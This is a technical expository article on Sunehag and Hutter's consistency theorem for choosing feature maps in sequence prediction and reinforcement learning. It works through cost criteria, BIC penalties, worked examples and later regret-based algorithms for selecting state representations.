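# Sunehag and Hutter's consistency theorem for feature Markov processes

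## Choosing a state summary from an agent's history

The consistency theorem for feature Markov processes is a result in sequence prediction. It concerns a predictor that cannot use its whole history and must reduce it to one of a small number of states. In *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2010) study a rule for choosing among the many possible reductions. The rule fits a probabilistic model to the data under each candidate reduction, measures how improbable the data are under that model, adds a penalty for the model's size, and selects the candidate with the lowest total. Sunehag and Hutter prove that, for a finite list of candidates and a suitable source of data, there is a finite time after which the rule selects only candidates whose fitted models converge to the best one available. Statisticians call a selection rule with this kind of guarantee consistent.

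The question behind the theorem came from work on agents that learn to act. Hutter's *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (2009) proposed that an agent choose its own states by minimising a score of this type, but he had no proof that the minimum leads to the right states. The 2010 theorem establishes this for prediction. The paper devotes less than two pages near its end to agents that act, in a section that Sunehag and Hutter call "very brief".

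### Histories, states and feature maps

Hutter's setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns from rewards. The agent interacts with its environment in steps. At step t it receives an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₜ, which is a number. It then takes an action aₜ. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. Rewards can be rare. In chess, for example, they might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every move before the end. The history hₜ is the string o₁r₁a₁ … oₜrₜ, which is all the information the agent has when it chooses aₜ.

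The simplest way for an agent to learn from experience is to count how often each action led to reward in a given situation. This fails if the situation is the agent's whole history, because the history grows with every step and so never repeats. Hutter (2014) notes in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* that this rules out any learning algorithm that relies on visit frequencies. To learn by counting, the agent must treat some different histories as the same situation.

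A feature map, written Φ, does this grouping by assigning each history to one of finitely many states, sₜ = Φ(hₜ). In chess against an opponent whose style of play never changes, Φ can return the current board and drop the earlier moves. In classical mechanics, two consecutive snapshots are enough, but one is not, because it gives the positions of objects without their velocities. The most detailed map returns the whole history unchanged, which loses no information but is useless for learning because its states never recur.

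The usual standard for a good set of states is that they form a Markov decision process, or MDP. In an MDP, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the probability of each reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Small MDPs are well understood. An agent can estimate the probabilities by counting, since the states repeat, and once it knows them it can compute its best action in polynomial time. Hutter proves in the 2014 paper that when a map produces an exact MDP, the best policy for that small process is also the best policy for the original problem.

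Few maps are that good. If a map separates too few histories, its states may not be enough to express the best policy, as the thesis *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. Separating too many histories slows learning, because the agent has too many state-action pairs to try.

Human designers used to find a map between these extremes. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, called this an art and set out to automate it. In his ΦMDP framework, the agent scores candidate maps on its own history and uses the one with the lowest score. While it waits for the next observation, it tries small changes to the map, such as splitting a state or merging two, and mostly keeps those that lower the score. It then counts transitions and rewards between the current states, solves the resulting MDP, and acts. Hutter also adds an imaginary state with a very high reward,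 which appears easiest to reach through actions the agent has seldom tried. Without something like this, the agent might settle early on a mediocre policy and never gather the data it needs to improve.

### AIXI and its scaled-down form

Hutter described ΦMDP in 2009 as "a scaled-down practical instantiation of AIXI", an ideal agent he had defined some years before. AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions, and discards those that contradict the history. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so short programs count for much more than long ones. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighted average. No computer can run AIXI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) called it more a formal definition than an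 algorithm, since a computation can only approach its choices in the limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report Hutter co-wrote, still describes scalable practical algorithms as elusive.

ΦMDP keeps AIXI's general setting, in which the designer assumes very little about the environment, and its preference for simple explanations. It replaces AIXI's average over all programs with a single small MDP, and it does not model the observations in full. A robot with a camera does not need to predict every pixel of the next image if a few features of the scene determine what reward will follow. Hutter therefore expected ΦMDP to need less computation than agents that model everything they see. ΦMDP is only loosely an instantiation of AIXI, however. The 2009 paper contains no theorem that connects ΦMDP's behaviour to AIXI's, and by 2012 Hutter was listing feature reinforcement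 learning under "more practical but less general work".

### The original cost

The score that Hutter proposed, called the original cost here, is a length in bits. It comes from the minimum description length principle. Under this principle, the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest exact encoding of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself.

The first case is a sequence of n symbols drawn independently from an alphabet of m symbols. If the symbol probabilities are known, a standard code needs about −log₂ P bits for a sequence of probability P. If they are unknown, the observed frequencies p₁, …, pₘ can replace them. The sequence then takes n·H bits, where H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ is the entropy of those frequencies, the average number of bits per symbol.

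The receiver of the code also needs the frequencies. Writing each one out exactly would take about log n bits, but that precision would be wasted, because n samples fix a probability only to within roughly 1/√n. Half of log n bits is enough for each. Only m − 1 of them need encoding, since the last follows from the rest. The code length is therefore

CL = n·H + ((m − 1)/2)·log n

up to a constant. A thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 900 times have an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss, so they take about 469 bits for the tosses and 5 for the frequency, against 1,000 bits for writing the tosses out one by one. Hutter reaches the same formula, give or take a constant, by four different routes.

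States in an MDP are not independent of one another, so the formula does not apply to the state sequence as a whole. It does apply to pieces of it. Fix one state and one action, and collect the states that came next each time the agent took that action in that state. In an MDP these successors are independent draws from one distribution, and the formula gives their code length. Adding up over all pairs of state and action gives the code length of the state sequence given the actions. The rewards work the same way, except that the pieces are now the rewards that followed each combination of state, action and next state. The original cost adds the two code lengths and a charge for describing the map:

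Cost(Φ) = CL(states given actions) + CL(rewards given states and actions) + CL(Φ)

Although the agent ultimately cares about reward, the criterion needs the state code as well as the reward code. The reward code takes the states as given, so a sufficiently detailed map can make the rewards trivial to encode by moving all the complexity into the states. The state code counts that complexity. On its own, the state code is shortest, at zero bits, for the map that sends every history to a single state, which hides any pattern in the rewards. Hutter argues that the sum of the two code lengths is smallest for a map that keeps all the information relevant to predicting rewards and nothing else. The penalty for the map's complexity, which the 2008 version lacked, mainly breaks ties by favouring the simpler of two maps that agree on every history so far but differ on longer ones.

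That argument is informal, and the minimum description length (MDL) principle does not make it rigorous. The principle ordinarily compares different encodings of the same data. Here the code also encodes the states, which are not data. Each candidate map produces its own state sequence, so the scores of two maps measure encodings of different things. Hutter wrote that the criterion was "strongly motivated by the rigorous MDL principle" but that he was using the principle outside its usual context. He acknowledged that the sum cannot be read as an ordinary code length for a model plus its data.

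### Hutter's two-observation example

Hutter tested the idea on an example small enough to work by hand. Each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The agent has only one action. The candidate maps keep the last k observations as the state. To simplify the calculation, Hutter set the penalty for the map to zero and encoded each reward given only the current state.

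Keeping two observations is plainly right, since they determine the reward. The costs for a history of n = 1,000 steps bear this out:

| Observations kept | States | State code (bits) | Reward code (bits) | Original cost | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2n + 1.5 log n | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2n + 4 log(n/2) | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | n + 12 log(n/4) | 1,096 |
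| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | n + 40 log(n/8) | 1,279 |

If the summary keeps no observations, there is only one state, so encoding the states takes no bits. The four rewards occur equally often, so each takes two bits. A model with a single state cannot capture the pattern that a reward of 3 never follows a reward of 0.

When the state keeps two observations, each state has two equally likely successors, so encoding the next state takes one bit per step. The state determines the reward, which therefore needs no further bits. The remaining 96 bits encode the model's parameters. Each of the four states has three transition frequencies and three reward frequencies, and each frequency takes ½ log 250 bits. Most of these frequencies turn out to be zero, but the agent has to learn that.

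The map that keeps one observation scores worse than the map that keeps none, even though it retains half the relevant information. A current observation of 0 leaves only the rewards 0 and 2 possible, which saves one bit per step in encoding the rewards. But encoding the states takes one bit per step, which cancels the saving, and the extra parameters make the total code longer. Hutter thought this was a quirk of such a small example and expected that some approximate map would usually score best in realistic problems.

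In the table, a map that keeps fewer than two observations wastes about one bit at every step, so its disadvantage grows in proportion to the data. A map that keeps three wastes bits only on extra parameters, and that waste grows with the logarithm of n. When the history lengthens from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the gap between keeping none and keeping two widens from about 900 bits to nearly 10,000, while the gap between keeping three and keeping two grows from 183 bits to 276. The 2010 theorem also relies mainly on a penalty that grows more slowly than the data.

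### Whether the lowest cost picks the right states

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) gives a much worse example than the one-observation map, an environment in which the original cost is lower for a map that carries no information. There are two possible observations. At each step the observation stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. When it switches, the reward is 1 with probability 0.1, and in all other cases the reward is 0.

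The informative map has two states, "just switched" and "did not switch". Coding its states takes 0.47 bits per step and coding its rewards takes 0.047, for a total of 0.517. The one-state map needs no bits for its states and 0.08 bits per step for its rewards. The informative map therefore saves about 0.03 bits per step on rewards but uses 0.47 more on states. Because these are rates per step, a longer history does not change which map has the shorter code. The agent's actions have no effect in this environment, so using the one-state map loses it no reward here. But wherever rewards are rare, a reward code has few bits to save, and the bits added by the state code can far exceed that saving. Yang-Zhao and colleagues drop the state code from their own agent's criterion for this reason.

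In both of his early papers, Hutter warned that the original cost probably penalises large sets of states too heavily. He offered a variant, ICost, that scores only the rewards, summing over all the state sequences that could have produced them. He ended the 2009 paper with a short list of major open problems, including whether minimising ICost "is the right criterion".

A year later Sunehag and Hutter took up that question, remarking that the framework had appeared "without theory or empirical studies". They began with a simpler problem without actions or rewards, where the only task is to predict how a sequence of symbols will continue.

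## The case of predicting a sequence

In the prediction problem, the history is the string of symbols y₁ … yₙ seen so far, drawn from a finite alphabet. Sunehag and Hutter's main result for this setting is Theorem 26. It assumes a finite list of candidate feature maps, each from a finite-state machine with bounded memory. It also assumes that a machine of this kind generates the data and can get from any of its states to any other. Under these assumptions, with probability one, the fitted parameters of every candidate converge and the criterion is consistent from some finite time N on.

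### Machines with bounded memory

A finite-state machine computes its next state from its current state and the next symbol, so sₙ = ψ(sₙ₋₁, yₙ) for some fixed function ψ. Such a map can run indefinitely without storing the history. The machine can also generate data if each state has its own probabilities for the next symbol. It draws a symbol from the current state's probabilities, moves to the state that ψ specifies, and repeats. The sampling is ergodic if the machine can reach every state from every other. Otherwise, the machine might enter one of two groups of states that it can never leave, and a single history would then contain no information about the other group.

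Memory is bounded if some fixed number of recent symbols always determines the state. The simplest examples are maps that keep the last k symbols. Suffix trees need fewer states because they use older symbols only where it helps. Garivier (2008), *Context-Tree estimation via algorithm Context and Penalized Maximum Likelihood*, gives a binary example with the states 1, 10, 100 and 000, where the newest symbol is written last. The state records how long ago the last 1 occurred, up to three steps. A map that always kept three symbols would need eight states instead of four. The saving matters more with larger alphabets and longer memories. Garivier counts about 12,000 parameters for a model of biological sequences that uses the previous six letters in an alphabet of four.

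Even a machine with two states can lack bounded memory. Call the states E and O. From E, the machine emits 0 or 1 with equal probability. It stays in E after a 0 and moves to O after a 1. From O, it always emits 1 and returns to E, so 1s come in runs of even length. After a 0 the machine is certainly in E, but if the last ten symbols were all 1s, it could be in either state, depending on when the run began. Ten symbols fail to determine the state about 3% of the time and twenty fail about 0.1% of the time, and no finite number is always enough.

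### The fitted model and its cost

To score a map, Sunehag and Hutter turn it into a hidden Markov model (HMM), a Markov chain in which each state emits symbols with fixed probabilities. Fitting the model only requires counting, because the map computes the states. In most uses of HMMs the states are unknown, which makes fitting hard. The estimated probability of moving from state s to state s′ is the share of visits to s that were followed by s′. The estimated probability that s emits y is the share of visits to s at which the latest symbol was y. If the state includes the latest symbol, as it does for a map that keeps the last one or two symbols, the emissions are certain and only the transitions are uncertain.

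The sequence cost of a map with S states is

Cost(Φ) = −log Pr(y₁ … yₙ | fitted model) + pen(n, S)

With logarithms to base 2, the first term is the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using the fitted model. Every candidate encodes the same symbols, so their scores are comparable, unlike those under the original cost function. The penalty must increase with n and with S, and for each S the ratio pen(n, S)/n must go to zero. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds half of log n for each free parameter. Hutter's code length for frequencies contains the same term.

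Sunehag and Hutter call a map correct if its states form an ergodic Markov chain, each symbol depends on the past only through the current state, and the resulting HMM is the true distribution of the data. For a correct map, the fitted probabilities converge to the true ones for strings of any fixed length. The fitted model can then forecast the next symbol, the next hundred symbols, or how often an event occurs in the long run.

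### Why the criterion settles

The proof first shows that the frequency of every finite string in the data converges. This follows from the law of large numbers, because an ergodic machine spends a fixed long-run fraction of its time in each state, and from each state it produces any given string with a fixed probability. Sunehag and Hutter also call a sequence ergodic if its string frequencies converge in this way.

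If the machine has bounded memory, this convergence implies that the fitted parameters also converge (Proposition 25). Under the map that keeps two symbols, for example, a move from state 01 to state 11 occurs exactly when the string 011 appears. The estimated transition probability is the number of times 011 has appeared divided by the number of times 01 has appeared, and both frequencies converge. In a more complicated bounded-memory machine, several strings may correspond to one transition, but only finitely many. The argument does not cover the even-run machine, which moves from O to E at every second 1 of a run, because recognising that move can require looking back to the start of the run.

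The next step concerns the log-likelihood. Write θ₀ for the parameters of the true source and θ for those of some other HMM. The cross-entropy rate H(θ₀, θ) is the average number of bits per symbol needed to encode data from θ₀ with a code designed for θ. If the code is designed for θ₀ itself, this is the entropy rate of the source. Theorem 5, which comes from the general theory of HMMs, establishes that with probability one

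−(1/n) log Pr(y₁ … yₙ | θ) → H(θ₀, θ)

The convergence is uniform in θ, which the proof needs because the fitted parameters change with every new symbol. Convergence for each fixed θ would not be enough. A map's data cost per symbol therefore converges to the cross-entropy rate of its limiting model. By Theorem 7, only the true distribution minimizes this rate, though different parameter values can describe the same distribution and so have the same rate.

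Suppose one map's limiting cross-entropy rate is higher than another's by c. After n symbols, its data cost is higher by about cn bits. The worse map may have a smaller penalty, but the difference in penalties grows more slowly than n, so from some time on the worse map always has the higher total cost. This is Theorem 15. Because the list of maps is finite, there are only finitely many such times, and N can be the largest of them.

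### A binary chain

Consider a source in which a 1 follows a 0 with probability 0.1 and a 0 follows a 1 with probability 0.3. In the long run a quarter of the symbols are 1s. The candidates are the maps that keep the last 0, 1 or 2 symbols, and the penalty is BIC. For a typical history of 1,000 symbols, the costs in bits are about:

| Symbols kept | States | Free parameters | Limiting bits per symbol | Data cost | Penalty | Sequence cost |
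|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.811 | 811 | 5 | 816 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.572 | 572 | 10 | 582 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.572 | 571 | 20 | 591 |

The map that keeps nothing fits only the overall frequency of 1s and uses 0.239 extra bits per symbol. The other two maps both lead to the true distribution. The source depends only on the latest symbol, so keeping a second symbol only adds two parameters. These still shorten the code length of the data by 1.4 bits on average, because they fit random variation in the sample.

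Without a penalty, the map that keeps two symbols would therefore be chosen however long the history became. Its family of models includes every model that the one-symbol map can produce, so its best fit can never be worse. van Handel (2009), in *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation*, gives this as the reason why unpenalised likelihood fails to find how many past symbols a source depends on. This failure does not contradict Sunehag and Hutter's result, because Theorem 26 guarantees a map whose model converges to the best one, but not necessarily the smallest such map. They first prove consistency for a finite class with no penalty (Proposition 12), then show that adding a sublinear penalty preserves consistency.

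In this example, BIC does select the smallest map. Its extra penalty for the two-symbol map is log n, about 10 bits at n = 1,000. The probability that chance patterns in the sample shorten the code by more than that is roughly 1/n, or one in a thousand. A penalty that grew extremely slowly would still satisfy Theorem 26, but the larger map could then keep being selected. The largest reductions in code length due to chance grow like log log n, so the penalty must grow at least that fast to rule out the larger map permanently.

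### Infinitely many maps

A finite list requires the designer to decide in advance how much memory could be useful. Every suffix tree, or every bounded-memory machine, would be a more natural class to consider, but then a sublinear penalty is no longer enough. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, a stretch of 30 tosses almost never repeats. Under the map that keeps the last 30 tosses, nearly every state occurs once, and the fitted model gives probability 1 to whatever happened next. It therefore encodes the data in close to zero bits, while the correct one-state model needs about 1,000. As the history grows, maps with longer memories can do the same. The penalty has to grow fast enough with the number of states to rule them all out, and under BIC it is about 5 billion bits for the 30-toss map.

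Sunehag and Hutter's Proposition 27 extends the result to countable classes under two conditions. The class must contain only finitely many maps of each size, which is true of suffix trees and of bounded-memory machines. The other condition concerns the penalty. Suppose that some map Φ₀ in the class leads to an optimal HMM with m states, and write θ̂₀ for its fitted parameters. From some time on, every HMM θ with M > m states must satisfy

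pen(n, m) − log Pr(y₁ … yₙ | θ̂₀) < pen(n, M) − log Pr(y₁ … yₙ | θ)

If this holds, the criterion eventually stops choosing maps with more than m states. Only finitely many maps remain, so the earlier finite theorem applies to them. Unlike that theorem, this version also guarantees that the chosen map has at most m states. Conjecture 28 is that BIC satisfies the penalty condition with probability one.

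The penalty in the conjecture comes from *The consistency of the BIC Markov order estimator* (Csiszár and Shields, 2000). Csiszár and Shields proved that, for Markov chains whose next symbol depends on the last k symbols, BIC eventually finds the correct k with no upper limit on the values it considers. *Consistency of the BIC order estimator* (Csiszár and Shields, 1999), which announced the result, sketches the proof. As long as k grows no faster than a small multiple of log n, the frequency of every string of length k stays close to its probability. A counting argument then excludes moderately large values of k, and a coding bound excludes the rest.

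The same work shows that the minimum description length principle can choose the wrong model. Csiszár and Shields replaced BIC with the coding formula that BIC approximates, and for fair coin tosses the chosen k goes to infinity. When no string of length k repeats, that formula gives the k-symbol model exactly n bits for n tosses. The correct model takes n bits plus about half of log n for its one parameter, so it is eventually not chosen.

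Conjecture 28 is harder than the Markov chain problem because Φ₀ must beat every larger HMM, including HMMs that no map in the class could produce. The likelihood of an HMM with truly hidden states is a sum over many possible state sequences and has no simple formula. *Context Tree Estimation in Variable Length Hidden Markov Models* (2011) attributes the difficulty to the gain from unnecessary parameters, which can grow without bound in HMMs but behaves like a well-understood random variable in ordinary models.

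Heavier penalties do work for HMMs. In *Optimal error exponents in hidden Markov models order estimation*, Gassiat and Boucheron (2003) proved that a penalised likelihood criterion finds the correct number of hidden states without assuming an upper limit on that number. Sunehag and Hutter describe the penalty as log n times a cubic polynomial in the number of states. In *A minimum description length approach to hidden Markov models*, Chambaz, Garivier and Gassiat (2008) obtained a similar result for HMMs that emit numbers from Gaussian or Poisson distributions. Their penalty for each model also includes terms for all the smaller models. With four states it exceeds 19 log n, compared with 8 log n for BIC.

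When Sunehag and Hutter wrote, it was an open question whether BIC itself is enough. Gassiat and van Handel (2010), in *Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties*, reported that its consistency for HMMs was unknown even with an upper limit on the number of states. *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models* (2018) credits Gassiat and Boucheron with settling the finite-alphabet case, but that is hard to reconcile with what Gassiat wrote in 2008 and 2010. The 2018 paper proves BIC consistent for nested HMMs under regularity conditions. The penalty condition requires more, since a single time N must work against HMMs of every larger size. *Consistent Order Selection under Non-Identifiability and Dependence* (2026) proves that a BIC-type penalty selects the right order for some other models of dependent data, but only with probability approaching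 one. A search of this literature found no proof of Conjecture 28.

For suffix trees, the conjecture may not matter much. *Consistency of the Unlimited BIC Context Tree Estimator* (Garivier, 2006) proved that if a finite suffix tree generates the data, BIC eventually selects that tree from suffix trees of all sizes. Garivier also gave an algorithm that finds the lowest-scoring tree in time proportional to the length of the data. A predictor that considers only suffix trees doesn't need to outperform arbitrary HMMs, so if the true tree is in its class, Garivier's theorem provides what Proposition 27 was meant to provide.

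### When no map is correct

Theorem 15 applies even when no candidate map is correct. If the data come from an ergodic HMM and the candidates' parameters converge, the criterion settles on the maps with the lowest cross-entropy rate, meaning those that need the fewest bits per symbol to encode the data. For example, the even-run source has an entropy rate of 0.667 bits, which no map that keeps a fixed number of symbols reaches. Keeping 0, 1, 2 or 3 symbols gives rates of 0.918, 0.874, 0.792 and 0.770. Given these four maps, the criterion eventually always chooses the one that keeps 3, although its model sometimes wrongly allows a run of 1s to end at an odd length.

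If maps of every length were available, the criterion's choice would never converge to a single map, because a longer memory always improves the model. *Divergence rates of Markov order estimators and their application to statistical estimation* (2013) reports that the memory length selected by BIC goes to infinity for sources with infinite memory. Proposition 27 does not apply in this case, because no map in the class attains the optimum.

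### How long the criterion takes

Theorem 26 gives no bound on N, and N can be large when the difference between two models is small. Suppose that a 1 follows a 0 with probability 0.24 and follows another 1 with probability 0.28. As in the binary chain above, a quarter of the symbols are 1s, but ignoring the latest symbol now adds only about 0.001 bits per symbol to the code length. BIC will typically need roughly 5,000 symbols to select the correct map. A heavier penalty delays the correct selection further. For example, a penalty of 10√n per parameter also meets the conditions of the theorem, but in the original chain, where BIC needs only a handful of symbols, it would select the one-state map until n reached about 1,750.

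Other researchers have derived rates for suffix trees. According to Garivier's 2008 slides, the chance of choosing too small a tree falls exponentially with n, while the chance of choosing too large a tree falls more slowly. Leonardi (2007), in *Rate of convergence of penalized-likelihood context tree estimators*, bounded the probability of error for a family of penalties that includes BIC, and found that it can fall fastest with a penalty of the form n to the power α, with α between 0 and 1. Garivier objected that the bounds available in 2008 required every symbol to have at least some minimum probability in every context. Sources with forbidden strings, such as the even-run machine, violate that condition.

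## The cases of side information and of an agent that acts

Sunehag and Hutter extend their result to prediction with side information before they turn to agents. At each step the predictor receives a pair (xₜ, yₜ), with both parts drawn from finite alphabets, and has to predict only y. The side information x might be the weather, for example, when y is a shop's daily sales. A feature map now assigns a state to every history of pairs.

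### Scoring the pairs or scoring y alone

One option is to treat each pair of x and y as a single symbol and apply the sequence cost to the sequence of pairs. Theorem 26 then applies unchanged, and the fitted model of the pairs also gives forecasts of y. But the states must also contain the information that helps predict x. If x is the weather and y is sales, modelling x may take far more states than modelling y.

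The other option is ICost, Hutter's variant that scores only y. It has the same formula as the sequence cost, but the probability of y is harder to compute. The map uses x to compute the states, so they can't be determined from y alone, and the probability becomes a sum over all the state sequences that could have produced y. Hutter computes a sum of this kind as a product of n small matrices, in time proportional to n times the square of the number of states. The side information affects ICost only through the fitted probabilities, which are computed from counts of the actual states.

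If a bounded-memory machine generates the pairs ergodically, Theorem 29 gives ICost the same guarantee as Theorem 26, but for models of y alone.

Side information can improve the best available model. Suppose y comes from the even-run machine and x reports which state, E or O, the machine is in. A map that keeps the latest pair of x and y has three states and fits the source exactly. Its ICost per symbol approaches the entropy rate, even though ICost does not score x. A map that keeps only a fixed number of past y symbols could not reach that rate.

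Sunehag and Hutter warn that the meaning of Theorem 29 is less clear than that of Theorem 26. The theorem guarantees the right distribution for y, but not that the chosen map will use x to predict y. If x helps predict y only a limited number of steps ahead, it does not change the entropy rate, because the entropy rate is an average over an unlimited future.

In the simplest case, x is a sequence of fair coin flips and y repeats the previous x, so the last x determines the next y. But y alone is also a sequence of fair coin flips, and no model can encode it in fewer than about n bits on average. ICost is therefore about n bits for every map, and the one-state map has the lowest total cost because its penalty is smallest. That map leads to the correct distribution of y, as Theorem 29 guarantees, but it predicts the next symbol correctly only half the time.

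The sequence cost on pairs avoids this mistake. A one-state map needs two bits per step, one for x and one for y. A map that keeps the latest pair needs only one, because the x in the current state determines the next y. Over n steps the difference is n bits, which eventually exceeds any penalty the theorem allows.

### When the costs agree

Sunehag and Hutter also define a score they call OCost, which is Hutter's original cost rewritten for prediction, with y in place of the rewards and no actions:

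OCost(Φ) = −log Pr(s₁ … sₙ) − log Pr(y₁ … yₙ | s₁ … sₙ) + pen(n, S)

According to their Remark 31, OCost equals the sequence cost on pairs if the map is injective, meaning here that the states reveal every pair. Any suffix tree that keeps at least the latest pair has this property. Encoding the states is then the same task as encoding the pairs. For other maps the scores can differ, as they do in the coin example. Without the penalties, the costs in bits are about:

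| Map keeps | States | Sequence cost on pairs | OCost | ICost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 2n | n | n |
| latest x | 2 | 2n | 2n | n |
| latest x and y | 4 | n | n | n |

Keeping x alone does not help, because each state of the fitted HMM emits the symbol that arrives at the same step, and the current x has no bearing on the current y. Under OCost, the four-state map only ties with the one-state map, which is not injective and for which ignoring x adds nothing to the OCost. The penalty then selects the one-state map. Sunehag and Hutter warn of this outcome for maps that are not injective.

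Sunehag and Hutter add that all three scores coincide when there is no side information. This is true if only one state sequence of the fitted HMM could have produced y, for instance when each state includes the latest symbol. Otherwise OCost is higher, because it uses the probability of only one state sequence while the other two scores add up the probabilities of all of them.

### An agent that acts

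For an agent, Sunehag and Hutter treat the rewards as the sequence of interest and the observations and actions together as side information, so yₜ = rₜ and xₜ = (oₜ, aₜ). They reason that an agent that can predict which rewards follow from its actions could choose the actions that bring the most reward.

Theorem 34 extends the guarantee to this setting. It assumes a finite list of bounded-memory maps and an environment that is a bounded-memory machine. The machine's state and the agent's action fix the probabilities of the next observation and reward, and the outcome determines the machine's next state. The theorem also requires that, in each state, the share of the time that the agent takes each action converges. It also assumes that whenever these shares converge, the transition and emission frequencies converge to those of an ergodic HMM. Under these assumptions, ICost eventually selects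 only maps that lead to the optimal HMM for the rewards.

The condition on action shares is restrictive for an agent that is still learning. If the agent changes its policy whenever it selects a new map, the shares converge only if those changes eventually stop, which the theorem assumes rather than proves. An agent can also meet the condition without exploring, because the share of an action it never takes converges to zero. Sunehag and Hutter leave the choice of actions to "ongoing work".

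### A coin-matching example

The guarantee can mean little for an agent's reward, as a calculation from the two papers' definitions shows. At each step the observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the agent picks action 0 or 1 at random. The next reward is 1 if the action matches the observation and 0 otherwise. There are two candidate maps, one with a single state and one with two states that record the latest observation.

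Under the original cost, the one-state map needs no bits for states and one bit per step for rewards, because a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever action came before it. The two-state map needs one bit per step for states and none for rewards, because the state and action determine the reward. Both maps therefore need n bits for the data. With Hutter's parameter penalties added, the totals at n = 1,000 are 1,009 bits for one state and 1,044 for two. The gap grows with log n, so the one-state map still has the lower total with more data.

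ICost gives the same ranking. Hutter's version scores the rewards given the actions, while the 2010 version scores the rewards alone. In both cases the rewards are fair coin flips, which take about n bits to encode under either map. Hutter's parameter count adds 20 bits for the two-state map at n = 1,000 and nothing for the one-state map.

The assumptions of Theorem 34 all hold here, and so does its conclusion, since a single state gives exactly the right distribution for the rewards. But an agent with one state cannot base its action on the observation, so it earns 1/2 per step on average, whereas an agent with two states could earn 1.

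Starting the agent with the better map does not solve the problem. Suppose it acts at random for 500 steps and then matches the observation for another 500. Three quarters of the rewards are now 1s, so the one-state map can encode them in about 811 bits. The two-state map needs 1,000 bits under either of Hutter's criteria, because it has to account for the coin flips. As the agent plays better, its rewards become more predictable without any state, which strengthens the case for discarding the two-state map that lets it play well.

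Either of two changes to the score would break the tie in the original random-action example in favour of the two-state map or a finer one. The first is to give the state code less weight than the reward code, as later experiments did. The second is to apply the sequence cost to whole events, each consisting of an action and the observation and reward that follow it. A one-state map then needs three bits per step, while a map that keeps the latest event needs two. However, this second change requires modelling every observation, which ΦMDP was meant to avoid.

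### Choosing maps by the reward they earn

Other researchers kept Hutter's setting but judged maps by the reward an agent collects with them. They measured regret, which is T times the best achievable average reward per step, minus the total reward the agent collects in T steps. If regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible.

Maillard, Munos and Ryabko (2011) proved the first such bound in *Selecting the State-Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent has a finite list of J maps. At least one of them yields an MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the others can be arbitrary. With high probability, the regret against the best policy for the best Markov map is of order T^(2/3).

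Their algorithm, Best Lower Bound (BLB), works in stages, each twice as long as the one before. A stage of length τ starts with about τ^(2/3) steps of exploration, divided equally among the maps. During each map's share, BLB uses the states given by that map to run UCRL2, a standard algorithm for learning an unknown MDP. UCRL2 keeps error margins around its estimates and follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable MDP within those margins.

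For the rest of the stage, BLB exploits what it has found. It computes a lower bound for each map by subtracting a margin from the map's average reward during exploration. The margin is wider for maps with more states and narrower after longer exploration. BLB then runs UCRL2 on the map with the highest lower bound. If the average reward later falls below that bound, BLB drops the map until the end of the stage and moves to the next best.

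The exponent 2/3 balances the loss from exploring against the loss from inaccurate estimates. In a stage of a million steps, exploration takes 10,000 steps. Ignoring constants, an average over 10,000 steps is uncertain by about 0.01, and an error of 0.01 per step over a million steps adds up to a loss of another 10,000. More exploration would increase the first loss and reduce the second.

BLB never determines which map is Markov. Maillard and colleagues point out that a standard statistical test would need an assumption about how the wrong maps behave, and they make none. Using a wrong map does no harm as long as it yields as much reward as the right one would. In the coin-matching problem, the two-state map is Markov and allows a reward of 1 per step, so the bound guarantees that BLB's average reward approaches 1. BLB cannot use the one-state map for long because that map yields only half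 as much.

The bound is weak for moderate T. It depends on the diameter D of the MDP, the expected time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. D is not an input to BLB, so the algorithm has to use a guessed value, which can add a constant as large as 2^D.

Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, announced an algorithm called OMS with regret of order √T and no such constant. This order is the best possible even for an agent that knows the right map from the start. But OMS and its analysis build on the algorithm REGAL.D, and in 2018 Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric pointed out a mistake in the proof of REGAL.D's regret bound. According to Ortner, Pirotta and colleagues (2019), in *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, this mistake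 also invalidates the result for OMS, so their abstract gives T^(2/3) as the best earlier bound.

Their own algorithm, UCB-MS, restores the √T rate with a new proof, so the rate now depends on the 2019 paper's proof. UCB-MS computes the highest average reward that is plausible under each map, given the data so far, and follows the map with the highest value. If the rewards fall further below that value than they would under a Markov map, UCB-MS eliminates the map. If no maps remain, it doubles its guess for the diameter and starts again with the full list. For maps with S states each and A actions, regret is of order D·S·√(J·A·T), up to logarithmic factors. At a million steps, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, though the constants also affect the regret.

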